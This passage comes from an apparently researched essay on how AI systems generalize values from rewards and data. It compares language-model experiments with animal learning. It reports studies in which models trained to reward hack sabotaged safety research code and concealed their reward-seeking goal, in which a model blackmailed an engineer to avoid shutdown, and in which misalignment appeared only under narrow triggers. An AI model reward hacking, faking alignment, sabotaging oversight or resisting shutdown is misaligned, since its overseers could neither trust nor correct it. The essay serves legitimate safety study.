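*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) gives more direct evidence that the model reuses something it learned from text. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice in eight fields, including law, car maintenance and mathematics, produced emergent misalignment, while correct advice in the same fields didn't. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, and models that had never had safety training were just as vulnerable.

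Wang and colleagues' experiments with reward are the most relevant to the diamond agent. They trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. A reward is a single number, with far less information than a complete example answer, yet training in many of the fields they tested made the model broadly misaligned. They infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. In its written reasoning, the original model often referred to its role as ChatGPT, while the retrained model sometimes adopted another character, in one case a "bad boy" persona.

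They looked for this character inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained the autoencoder on pretraining data so that its features would reflect what the model had learned before it was trained to be an assistant. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning on bad data, then strengthened or weakened them one at a time to see which affected behaviour.

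Of the ten features with the strongest effects, the most important was the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. It also separated all the aligned models in the study from all the misaligned ones. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

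Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. They made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time by strengthening single features. They then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for the text most responsible for these features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

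A model can adopt a bad character without seeing an example of bad behaviour. Evans described an experiment in which his team trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless answers about matters such as a favourite composer, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. Each of the 90 answers could be true of many people, so a designer who checked the examples one by one would have found nothing to remove, but together the answers fitted only Adolf Hitler. When a question had the same format as those answers, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time and became broadly misaligned, although the training data contained no politics.

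These results support the optimists' premise more strongly than their conclusion. The models learned a broad concept that people easily recognise rather than an arbitrary rule about code or medicine, but it was the wrong concept. To predict what a model will learn, a designer therefore has to consider both the behaviour in the examples and what kind of character would behave that way.

A model can learn things from its data that people would not recognise there. In another experiment Evans described, his team taught a model to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The effect was strongest when both models started from the same pretrained model, so the numbers probably carried traces of that model's internal workings that no reader could see.

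Researchers still dispute the size and cause of emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when different judges score the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that trained characters carry over to new subjects, but that an evil character carries over less strongly than a sycophantic one or one that makes things up.

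It is also unclear how easily the effect can be reversed. Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 examples of secure code to remove almost all the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found very quick recovery at first, but traced most of it to a difference in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper describes the effect as real but more brittle than earlier work suggested.

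### Cheating in realistic training

Training on insecure code or bad medical advice is artificial, since no developer would do it to an assistant deliberately, but developers do reward cheating by accident. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with rewards in some of the coding environments the company uses for its real models. The model learned to cheat and also became misaligned in other ways.

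When researchers asked this model about its goals, it sometimes reasoned that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible and that people wouldn't like this, then answered that it wanted to be a helpful and harmless assistant. When they had it work on the code of an actual safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project. Evans regards the sabotage as much more serious than a chatbot praising Nazis, because it happened during realistic work and took some skill.

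Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting, greatly reduced the wider misalignment, even though the training still rewarded cheating. The explanation is the same as for the educational code. An assistant that cheats when its instructions forbid it, or don't mention it, behaves like a dishonest character, but one that cheats with permission can still be obedient. A designer can therefore influence what a model generalizes from a flawed reward without correcting the reward. The experiment that trained GPT-4o-mini on honest solutions also supports this conclusion.

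This is the best evidence that ordinary mistakes in rewards can teach a language model a broad and harmful character, but other models have not shown the effect consistently. Attempts to reproduce it with open-weight models in 2026 reliably produced cheating, but the wider misalignment was sometimes weak or absent. Wang and colleagues had earlier trained a model to cheat on real programming problems. It became more deceptive and more inclined to undermine oversight, but didn't give malicious answers to their general questions. The Anthropic model's training documents could have contributed to the effect if text that describes cheating as misconduct helps a model connect the two. The difference could also come from the models or the environments.

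Inoculation prompting has a weakness that ordinary tests can miss. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to do so. Without the instruction, the model seemed aligned on unrelated questions. With it, about 12 per cent of the answers were misaligned if the model had trained on its own false answers, and about 22 per cent if it had trained on another model's. Training with rewards normally uses a model's own answers, so the lower figure is probably closer to Anthropic's case. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

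### When good data hide a bad character

In real training, any harmful examples are likely to be a small part of a much larger, mostly good dataset. In the table of invented numbers, ten helpful conversations were enough to make a narrowly malicious character the most probable one. Dubiński and colleagues found that something like this does happen, but that the resulting character is broader than the training examples.

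Researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned. When asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry, the model sometimes recommended stealing cargo. It had learned malicious behaviour that extended beyond recipes, but only to questions about fish and the sea.

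They also mixed insecure code with helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions. When they told the model to write its answer as Python text, the rate was 25 per cent, and it was still 22 per cent when only a fifth of the data was insecure code. Fine-tuning on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code worked better, leaving a rate of 0.41 per cent with the Python instruction and about a tenth of that without it.

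This weakens the case for varied experience as a solution. Good examples taught the model where to behave well, but taught it less about situations that resembled the bad examples. The designer needs good examples for those situations too, and may not know which situations they are.

### Training for good character

If training on narrow bad behaviour can make a model's whole character worse, narrow good behaviour might improve it. Evans expects that training a misaligned model on very ethical behaviour in a single domain would improve it broadly. But he thinks the two cases differ in an important way in practice, because almost any kind of misalignment is bad, whereas developers want a very particular kind of good behaviour, and want it almost every time. With a billion users, a fault that appears once in a thousand conversations would still affect many people.

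*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models the reasons for good behaviour as well as showing them examples. Earlier models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced such behaviour by more than a factor of three, although neither the documents nor the stories resembled the test scenarios.

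A simpler experiment comes closest to the diamond agent's problem. Chloe Li and colleagues, in work published by Anthropic, trained models to prefer certain cheeses, after first giving different models documents that explained this preference by different values. The models all trained on the same examples about cheese, but each generalized according to the explanation in its documents, in its choices about art and transport and even in its political opinions. The examples fitted both values equally well, just as the first rewards fitted both "diamond" and "shiny", and the documents determined which value each model learned. The diamond agent's trainers can use this method only if the agent also learns from language.

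*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) cites several studies that found that explanations of values generalize better than rules or demonstrations. There is less agreement about what happens when later rewards contradict what the learner was taught.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. They trained it on a constitution with five rules, including avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation, and then used rewards to teach it to break them. In one test, they rewarded it for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82 per cent of these requests, compared with 60 per cent for the models trained on the constitution. After 120 steps, the rates were about the same. Continuing to reward the constitution on other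 questions slowed the rise in harmful answers but didn't prevent it.

The character training still had an effect, though. After retraining, the models with character training began 92 per cent of their harmful answers by arguing that their rules didn't apply, for example because a prison knife is only a small weapon. The original model did this in 34 per cent of its harmful answers after the same retraining. The models with character training seem to have kept the concept of harm but moved its boundary. Different learners with the same arrangement of concepts can also place a boundary differently, but here the reward moved it within a single model.

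In the other test, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded cheating on programming tasks. Models with character training learned to cheat on these tasks, as the original model did, but they cheated only about half as often as it did on dissimilar written tasks. None of the models became severely misaligned in general. So the effects of character training lasted best where the new rewards didn't oppose them.

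Khursheed and colleagues also compared constitutions that gave different reasons for the same rules, or no reasons, and found little difference. The cheese experiment tested something different, so the two results only seem to conflict. An explanation can determine which value a model learns when several fit the rewards equally well, but this is much harder when the rewards consistently favour breaking the rule. Their result is also only a first indication, because they ran the training once per constitution, on a single small model, and deliberately rewarded the bad behaviour.

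### Whether the results carry over to other learners

Even in language models, unusual prompts can undo behaviour that developers have trained extensively, including refusals to help with obviously serious harm.

In the discussion below *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes agrees that today's language models are basically fine, and thinks this comes mainly from imitating human text. But he expects the systems that eventually surpass people to learn without true imitation, as the brain does in his theory.

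Learning from human text first matters because a language model turns its predictions into behaviour. During pretraining it learns what a kind person would write next, and when people use it, it writes that, without needing a separate value function that favours kindness. A brain-like learner could read the same text and still get its values entirely from reward.

If Byrnes is right about future systems, we can learn little about them from emergent misalignment or from the success of training for good character, because both depend on characters that the model can already play. The results are more relevant to Turner's diamond agent, which trains on text and imitates people before its first reward. They would also matter for a brain-like learner if its value function could attach value to a whole character as easily as to a single concept, but none of these experiments tested whether it can.

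Even if pretraining on text continues, Byrnes expects reward to account for a growing share of training, which would leave imitation with less influence on what a model does. Khursheed and colleagues' results partly support this, since rewards overcame a trained rule within 120 steps, though only for the behaviour the rewards targeted. Byrnes also thinks competition will favour AIs that are more determined and more willing to bend rules, because they will have to act on their own against people who try to manipulate them.

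Evans suspects that most sophisticated goal-directed behaviour in current models comes from the characters they play, rather than from something alien underneath. But he thinks reward hacking may be an exception, since it may reflect a drive towards reward that training has not fully made part of the assistant's character.

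## What animals and people come to value from innate signals

If future AI systems get their values from reward, as Byrnes expects, animals are better evidence about them than language models are. Animals learn what to value from innate rewards. Experimenters can control what an animal sees and which of its actions bring food, so they can test which of several concepts it has learned.

### Pigeons that sort photographs

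In 1964, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland gave pigeons food for pecking at a key when a photograph contained a person, and nothing when it didn't. The birds learned quickly and could then sort photographs they had never seen. The review *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* (Pusch, Clark and colleagues, 2022) opens with Herrnstein and Loveland's conclusion that an animal readily forms "a broad and complex concept" if its situation demands one.

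But photographs of people also tend to contain certain colours and shapes, and a bird could sort by these alone. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, made such shortcuts harder to use. They trained 11 pigeons, each to pick out pictures of either trees, water or one particular woman. The pictures without trees included a vine on a cement wall and some celery. Those without water often showed things that were shiny, smooth and blue like water, and ice counted as a wrong answer.

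After about 75 training sessions, the researchers showed each group 800 new pictures. They measured the probability that a bird pecked faster at a picture containing its target than at one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.85 for trees, 0.79 for water and 0.79 for the woman, about the same as when the birds saw a mixture of old and new pictures.

The water experiment resembles the diamond agent's training once the trainers add shiny glass that brings no reward. The birds saw many shiny things that weren't water, and learned to tell most of them from water. They agreed with one another more about pictures without the target than about pictures with it. Several birds tended to respond to the same wrong pictures, which suggests that their concepts had similar faults.

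Later experiments tried to find out which features the pigeons were using. *Mechanisms of object recognition* (Soto and Wasserman, 2014), a review of 50 years of this research, reports that many features affect a pigeon's choice at once and their effects roughly add up. Aust and Huber found that pigeons trained to respond to people also responded to dolls, other primates and even birds, depending on how many features these shared with people. So the pigeons' concept of a person had a different boundary from ours.

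Aust and Huber also tested pictures that combined people with backgrounds previously linked to the opposite outcome. Pigeons that had earned food for pictures with people mostly responded based on the person, while those that had earned food for pictures without people showed no clear preference. The birds seem to have learned about the category as a whole only when they were rewarded while looking at an example of it.

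### When the birds learned something else

Medical images show more clearly when this kind of learning fails. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer* (2015), Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues trained pigeons to peck one button for malignant breast tissue and another for benign tissue. Each bird learned from 24 slides at a time. Accuracy on the first set rose from 50 to 85 per cent in 15 days. The birds then scored 85 per cent on new slides and 87 per cent on familiar ones. Either answer brought food on the new slides, so the birds couldn't have learned the correct responses from the rewards.

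Malignant samples tended to be darker, with more contrast. To test whether the birds relied on this, Levenson and colleagues trained four others on slides with a single hue and similar brightness. These birds also learned the task and did better than chance on new slides, but not as well as the birds trained in full colour. Colour and brightness therefore helped, but the birds could sort many of the slides by tissue structure alone. The birds had most trouble with a benign slide full of densely packed cells and a malignant one with unusually few, so they may have relied partly on how crowded the cells were.

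Four pigeons learned to find tiny calcium deposits in X-ray images, scoring 84 per cent on familiar images and 72 per cent on new ones. But when they had to tell malignant lumps from benign ones, they only memorised the pictures. After 80 days, two birds scored about 80 per cent on the familiar images and the other two about 60 per cent. On new images, they averaged 50 per cent on the first day and 44 per cent over the next four. Radiologists also find this task hard. A learner that can't extract a useful concept can still earn rewards by remembering individual cases, but those memories don't help it judge new ones.

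More examples help prevent this. According to Soto and Wasserman, pigeons that train on more pictures of a category learn it more slowly but do better on new pictures. Pigeons also seem inclined towards natural categories even when these aren't the best way to earn food. In one experiment with four keys, each picture of one kind of object was arbitrarily matched to one of two keys, and each picture of another kind to one of the other two. A pigeon would be right 25 per cent of the time by guessing, 50 per cent by knowing only the category, and 100 per cent by remembering every picture. The birds learned the categories first and the individual pictures only later. This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that animals trained with rewards tend to learn the category before the exceptions.

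But variety didn't help when a simple cue accompanied every example. Soto and colleagues trained pigeons to recognise long, thin objects from several angles, chosen so that the direction of an object's long axis always identified it. The birds did worse than chance on new views. Birds trained on the same views of less elongated objects, which lacked this cue, did better than chance. An agent that practises many tasks with diamonds that are always shiny has the same problem as the first group.

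Different birds can also learn different things from the same rewards. In *Focused and distributed*, Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman (2026) trained six pigeons to sort patterns of five coloured circles into two categories. One circle always indicated the right category. In each pattern, three of the other four also indicated the right category and one indicated the wrong one. Each of those four was therefore right 75 per cent of the time, but a bird that followed their majority would always be right.

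All six birds reached 90 per cent accuracy, the fastest in 5 days and the slowest in 36. When the perfect cue then conflicted with most of the others, the birds followed it 76.4 per cent of the time on average, but individual birds differed widely. According to a statistical model of their choices, one bird used only the perfect cue, another relied on it heavily, and the other four divided their attention more widely. Two birds first focused on one of the weaker cues and switched to the perfect one only after seeing test patterns with some circles missing.

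General learning can explain most of what the pigeons did. Soto and Wasserman reproduce many of the results with a model in which each picture activates a large number of features, and errors in predicting reward change how strongly each feature is connected to the bird's responses. Features that many members of a category share appear more often, so their connections strengthen sooner. Their model is very close to the weighted-sum model of the diamond agent and would be easy to build into a machine.

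The model also predicts that an early solution can stop a learner from finding a better one. Soto and Wasserman first made pigeons memorise the correct response to each picture, then removed half the pictures so that the category alone gave the right answer. The birds already knew the correct responses, so they made few errors and learned little about the category. They did worse on new pictures than birds that had started with the category task. People showed the same effect, which supports Turner's claim that early values can block later ones, whether the result is good or bad.

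Unlike an untrained network, pigeons start with visual systems that already compute useful features, and Soto and Wasserman think training mainly changes which of these affect behaviour. Pretraining gave a similar advantage to the image networks that needed only a new last layer to classify birds, so this part of the pigeons' success doesn't depend on anything that only evolution could provide.

### Chicks and the first thing they see

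When a pigeon pecks at a picture of a tree to get food, that doesn't show it cares about trees. Newly hatched chicks provide a better test of valuing something in itself, because they imprint: they become attached to an object they see soon after hatching and try to stay near it. Justin Wood's laboratory raises chicks in chambers where the only objects are on two screens. Food is always available, so a chick doesn't have to approach a screen to eat.

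*A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* (Wood and Wood, 2015) describes an experiment with ten chicks that hatched in darkness. In the first week, each chick saw a single object, and the display switched every second between three views of it, 15 degrees apart. In the second week, one screen showed this object from various angles, while another showed an unfamiliar object from the angle the chick was used to.

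The unfamiliar object was therefore often the better match for the images the chick had seen. A program that compared pixels would have chosen correctly for only 20 per cent of the sets of views, and a model of early visual processing for 28 per cent. The chicks spent more time with the familiar object in 59 per cent of the trials, and larger rotations made no clear difference. But only five of the ten chicks did reliably better than chance when the researchers left out the familiar views.

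The other five had also become attached to something, since all ten chicks stayed close to the object most of the time during rest periods, when it appeared as it had in the first week. These five may have valued the object only as it looked from the front, or they may have recognised it from other angles too weakly for the test to detect. A chick that has seen three similar views of an object has little reason to distinguish the object from its front.

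Richer experience seems to help. In an earlier study with the same two objects, chicks saw 72 images of an object turning smoothly through 60 degrees, and most recognised it from new views. The kind of experience also matters. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks raised with solid-looking objects learned to recognise them, while chicks raised with line drawings of the same objects failed, even when the drawings turned through a full circle.

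Preferences for certain kinds of movement could complicate such tests. Lemaire (2020), in *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects*, tried to reproduce a reported preference for slow rotation and found that chicks preferred fast rotation. A speed preference is less of a problem for Wood and Wood's result, because their two objects moved at similar speeds.

Direct comparisons with machines, such as *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, can test how much of the chicks' success a general learning system could match. The attachment itself clearly comes from an innate drive to stay near something the chick saw early in life. After a critical period, the chick's idea of that thing changes little. The drive and this stability allowed Wood and Wood to run well over a hundred test trials on each chick.

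Imprinting in chicks is, in Byrnes's terms, a natural case of stopping the updates before experience can spoil the value. A chick attaches to the first large moving thing it sees. On a farm that is usually its mother, so the genes don't need to contain a concept of "mother". In the laboratory, the chick will attach to a shape on a screen if it sees that first.

### Rats, poison and salt

Some animals also have built-in limits on which cues can gain value from which outcomes. John Garcia and Robert Koelling showed this in *Relation of Cue to Consequence in Avoidance Learning* (1966). Rats drank flavoured water from a spout, and each lick set off a flash of light and a click. The experimenters made some of the rats ill with X-rays or a toxin, and gave others an electric shock to the feet. They then tested the flavour separately from the light and click. Rats that had been ill avoided the flavoured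 water but kept drinking the water that came with the light and click. Shocked rats did the reverse.

Salience can't explain this result, because both groups had experienced the same mixture of cues and would both have learned to avoid the flavour if it had been stronger. The rats behaved as if they had a different learning rate for each pairing of a cue with an outcome, high for taste with illness and low for light with illness. In 1982, Gemberling and Domjan found a similar bias in one-day-old rats, which suggests that it doesn't come from experience with earlier meals.

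In nature, the bias helps a rat identify the cause of its illness after a single bad meal. Without it, the rat would have to sort through everything it saw, heard and smelled in the hours before it fell ill. But the bias finds the right cause only when illness comes from food or drink, so rats made ill by X-rays wrongly blamed the harmless flavoured water.

A machine would have no such rule unless someone wrote it. The designer of the diamond agent could, in principle, give "diamond" a higher learning rate than "shiny", but would first have to find both concepts inside the network. Evolution could do something similar for taste because taste has its own nerves, whose place in the brain hardly varies from one rat to another.

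In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) taught rats that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of extremely salty water in the mouth. The rats soon avoided the lever. The researchers then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it and sniffed and nibbled it, though they had not yet tasted salt while short of sodium.

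*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* notes that laboratory animals almost never run short of sodium because their food contains plenty of it. So the rats couldn't have learned from experience that salt is good when they need it. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* also emphasises that this change doesn't depend on relearning.

A simple value function would have to relearn the lever's value from new tastes of salt. Suppose the lever has a learned value of −1, salt is now worth +1, and each taste moves the lever's value a tenth of the way towards +1. The rat would need seven tastes before the lever's value rose above zero. Robinson and Berridge's rats needed none, so their brains must have stored more than how bad the lever had been.

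One explanation is that the rat learns that the lever predicts a salty taste, and its innate circuits then set the value of that prediction according to what the body needs. This fits Byrnes's idea that the brain predicts many innate signals separately. Another explanation is that bodily needs directly change how attractive a learned cue is. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces this idea to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who suggested that hunger or thirst changes the attractiveness of a cue much as it changes the pleasure of food or water.

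In both explanations, the flexibility depends on an innate response to salt. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that tasting salt normally made the rats' dopamine neurons less active. After sodium depletion, the same taste caused a burst of activity larger than the earlier response to sugar. According to the paper, no other known food can switch between punishment and reward in this way.

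If an AI predicted outcomes separately from their value, engineers could change its reward function and see its choices change at once. But they would need a signal for the outcome they cared about. Evolution could make salt rewarding because the tongue detects sodium. No sense organ detects fairness or a friend's happiness, yet people come to value both.

### How people come to care about their families

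Turner's *Human Values & Biases Are Inaccessible to the Genome* (2022) argues that genes can't identify in advance which neurons will hold a concept such as "my brother". They can connect a reward to a sweet taste because they can specify where that signal enters the brain. Turner infers that genes can't directly instill most human values, which must come mainly from simple innate signals and a general learning process.

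The result is nonetheless fairly reliable. Most people come to care about particular members of their family, and not just about the pleasant feelings those people cause. Many parents would refuse a drug that made them feel certain their children were happy no matter what happened to the children. Turner and Pope regard this as evidence that a crude reward can produce values about real things without anyone specifying those things exactly.

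Pope adds that people's values are predictable from what they found rewarding. Someone who grew up with a dog they loved probably doesn't want a future without dogs. If the innate rewards for playing with dogs were a little stronger, Pope would expect the person to like dogs a little more, not to want to fill the universe with tiny dog faces. He also expects such a person to keep caring about dogs if the person became very powerful.

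People who have been blind from birth lack every innate reward that depends on sight, and the parts of their brains that would normally process vision take on other functions. Yet they grow up with ordinary human values. Blindness was such a disadvantage for our ancestors that evolution probably never had the chance to adapt the way people form values to it. Pope concludes from this that the formation of human values can't depend on very precise settings.

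Byrnes agrees that genes can't locate the neurons that represent "my brother", but he thinks innate circuits shape people's values much more than Turner and Pope allow. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he suggests that the brainstem contains crude detectors for people, which respond to faces, voices and certain kinds of touch. Their responses train a second detector, which can use anything in the world model as evidence that a person is present. Once trained, the second detector also responds when someone is only thinking about a person.

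On this theory, the learned detector updates only when the innate ones find a person. Suppose it responds with a strength of 1 to the thought of a friend in pain in another city. The innate detectors find nobody present. If the brain treated this as a correction and moved the response a tenth of the way towards zero each time, the response would fall to about 0.12 after 20 such thoughts, and the person would gradually learn that absent friends don't count. The response instead stays at 1, because the learning rate is zero when the innate detectors find nobody.

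To illustrate this result, Byrnes imagines that an all-powerful being offers him a bubble tea for his spouse if he agrees to destroy a planet of peaceful aliens. Nobody would ever find out. He would refuse because the thought of the aliens suffering is unpleasant in itself, even though he will never see them and they don't have faces. An AI whose reward depends only on its visible behaviour would feel no such aversion.

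This theory can also explain Pope's blind people, since they still have the signals from voices and touch. It suggests that a learner can form a concept without one of the several signals that normally lead to it. The learner would then need fewer signals than Pope's critics might fear, though still more than a single crude reward. Psychopathy is a harder case for Pope. Byrnes attributes compassion in most people to their innate social drives. If psychopaths lack some of these drives, as a participant in the discussion of Pope's argument also suggested, then growing up among the same people and learning the same concepts isn't enough to make someone care about others.

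Byrnes describes two main drives in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think a friend is happy and unpleasant to think a friend is suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think a friend approves of us and unpleasant to think they disapprove, and it eventually makes people take pride in being honest or helpful even when no one is watching. He thinks these drives reverse for people we regard as enemies, so that it is pleasant to think they are suffering, and he would leave this reversal out of an AI.

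The detectors do not settle who counts as a friend, or even as a person. Byrnes thinks they reliably respond to family members and not to bacteria, with many cases in between. Some people care about flies, while others think of bees as little machines until a friend or an article changes their minds. People also have a motive to ignore suffering when noticing it would be unpleasant. An AI with the same drives could err in either direction, by becoming indifferent to people or by spending resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

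Byrnes is also unsure whether these drives would survive great power. In the same notes, an imagined pessimist points out that Byrnes is often honest because he pictures himself being caught, and a superintelligent AI would know that nobody could catch it. An imagined optimist answers that people also want to look good to Jesus or a cartoon character, who can't punish them. The optimist also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The pessimist thinks this kind of pride lasts only if real people sometimes respond to it.

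Byrnes presents his circuit as a proposal, and no one has shown that the brain contains it. He and Turner can both cite the same success as evidence. If Turner is right, a designer needs a moderately good reward and a rich environment. If Byrnes is right, the designer also needs to write detectors that recognize people, a second detector that learns from the first ones, and a rule for when that second detector learns. Programmers could write these, but a machine won't have them by default.

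### Ice cream, sweeteners and two ways of keeping score

Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite lesson from humans. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare natural selection to the training of an AI. Selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and gave them a taste for sweetness and fat. Their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy, and ice cream, which would have been hard to predict from our ancestors' diet. Someone who knew only that humans like sugar, salt and fat might have predicted that they would eat bear fat with honey and salt.

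Evolution's "goal" is shorthand for genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of their genes individuals leave in later generations. People clearly fail by this standard, since they use contraception and very few try to have as many descendants as possible. Turner and Pope use a different standard, which can give a different result for the same behaviour. They ask whether people come to value the sorts of things that were present when their innate rewards arrived.

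| What someone does | Helps to pass on their genes | Brings innate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Eats ripe fruit when hungry | Yes | Yes |
| Drinks something sweetened with sucralose | No | Yes |
| Has sex with contraception | No | Yes |
| Raises an adopted child | Usually not | Yes |
| Refuses a blissful drug to look after their own children | Yes | No |

Pope argues that evolution is a poor guide to AI training because it shaped people's values only indirectly, through their innate rewards and learning process. Each person's values then formed from these and from their experiences. Once we know all three, knowing what selection favoured tells us nothing more about that person's values. AI training looks more like a person's life than like evolution, since the reward function stays fixed while the learner changes.

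Critics of this argument reply that someone still has to choose the AI's reward function, and that this job resembles evolution's. Pope thinks designers have easier ways to do it, such as learning a reward from people's judgements. That would be a better starting point than random mutation, but people's judgements contain predictable mistakes, which a learner can pick up.

The two sides are judging different steps. The designer of the diamond agent first turns a wish for diamonds into a reward function, and the agent then turns the rewards into values. Sucralose is an example of the first step failing, because sweetness is rewarding whether or not the food contains energy. The second step still works, since the eater comes to value exactly what the signal rewards. Parents' love for their children is a success of the second step, and probably of the first, because innate social signals usually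 reward treating children in ways that increase genetic fitness.

People like the sugar and fat in ice cream, as their innate signals would lead us to expect, which supports Pope's claim that values are predictable from rewards. But an observer who knew only those signals would hardly have predicted that people would want it frozen. An optimist can accept this, because a person who likes ice cream still likes sweet and fatty food. However, a prediction that is only roughly correct may not be enough for a designer who needs an AI to want one exact thing.

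Neither side wants an AI to value reward itself. In the last row of the table, the parent gives up a large reward for the sake of the children. By the usual definition, this parent's values don't match the reward function. Pope considers this mismatch good, because a learner that always sought the most reward would probably tamper with its reward signal. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree that such a learner is dangerous, but they think this mismatch is why designers can't choose what a powerful AI will want.

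The human case is less useful than it could be because evolution had no designer whose intentions we could compare with the outcome. No one wrote an innate circuit with the concept "my brother" in mind. When we say that people come to value the right things, we are judging by values that the same process gave us. An engineer who wants an agent to value diamonds has a target that was fixed beforehand, and an agent that came to love glitter instead would have missed it, even if it loved glitter as sincerely as people love their families.

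Pope gives human learning a weight of about 66 per cent and evolution about 4, partly because there have been billions of people, while evolution produced our species only once. He admits that people differ only within a narrow range. Their upbringings vary a great deal, but nearly all of them have much the same innate rewards, so we can't learn much even from billions of lives about what would happen with a reward function written by an engineer.

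## Tests on which the two sides predict different results

Both sides can usually explain a result once they know it. *Value generalisation 2*, a 2026 essay by Stuart Armstrong of the company Aligned AI, argues that AI systems will by default fail to extend human values to new situations. In the discussion below it, one participant describes a standoff between people who expect AI skills to improve until they are good enough and people who see the same basic problem return after every fix. The participant adds that both groups can treat the evidence as strong confirmation. We would learn more from an experiment if each side stated its prediction beforehand.

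### What makes a test decisive

For a test to distinguish the intended concept from the proxy, the two must predict the same rewards throughout training and lead to different choices afterwards. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) uses a "spurious ratio", the share of cases in which the proxy gives the same answer as the intended concept. A decisive test has a ratio of 1 in training and 0 afterwards, so that every choice is evidence for one concept over the other. If the ratio afterwards were 0.5, half of the test cases would not distinguish them.

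Researchers also have to show that the learner has both concepts. They can train a simple classifier to read "diamond" and "shiny" from the network's internal activity before the first reward. Without this check, they can't rule out that an agent that collects glass is unable to tell it from diamond, and nobody disputes that such agents exist.

An agent that chooses equally often between a dull diamond and shiny glass may value both or neither, so researchers should also offer each against a plain pebble. An agent that prefers both to the pebble values glitter "in addition to" diamonds, as Turner expects. Researchers could then offer it one diamond against two, five or ten pieces of glass, to measure how much glitter it would accept in place of a diamond. Soares and Turner disagree about where such mixed values lead.

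A result from one agent is weak evidence, since the random seed can determine which of two features a network follows. If each agent were equally likely to follow either feature, five agents would all follow the same one by chance about 6 per cent of the time, and ten agents about 0.2 per cent.

The test also needs ordinary cases in which the shiny stone is the diamond. Otherwise a learner could pass by rejecting whatever stands out, as the models in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* may partly have done.

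### Benchmarks with perfectly correlated features

Image classifiers provide the clearest examples so far. In HappyFaces, which Aligned AI introduced in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation*, every smiling face in the labelled pictures has the word "HAPPY" written across it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". A second, unlabelled set includes some pictures in which the face and the word conflict. The algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words. A program that used only the word for both answers would average 75 per cent on a balanced test. Aligned AI's own method reached 92.5 per cent when the face and the word conflicted in one in ten of the unlabelled pictures.

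In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong calls a version of this example a toy model of an AI tampering with its reward. In this version, an AI that produces images and gets its reward from the label learns to write "happy" on unsmiling faces.

The labelled pictures fit both a program that recognises facial expressions and one that reads text, so the designer could have wanted either. An experimenter could get either result by choosing which pairs of concepts to test. A fair test of whether learners favour the "natural" concept would therefore use many pairs and ask people beforehand, without showing them any results, what they think the designer meant.

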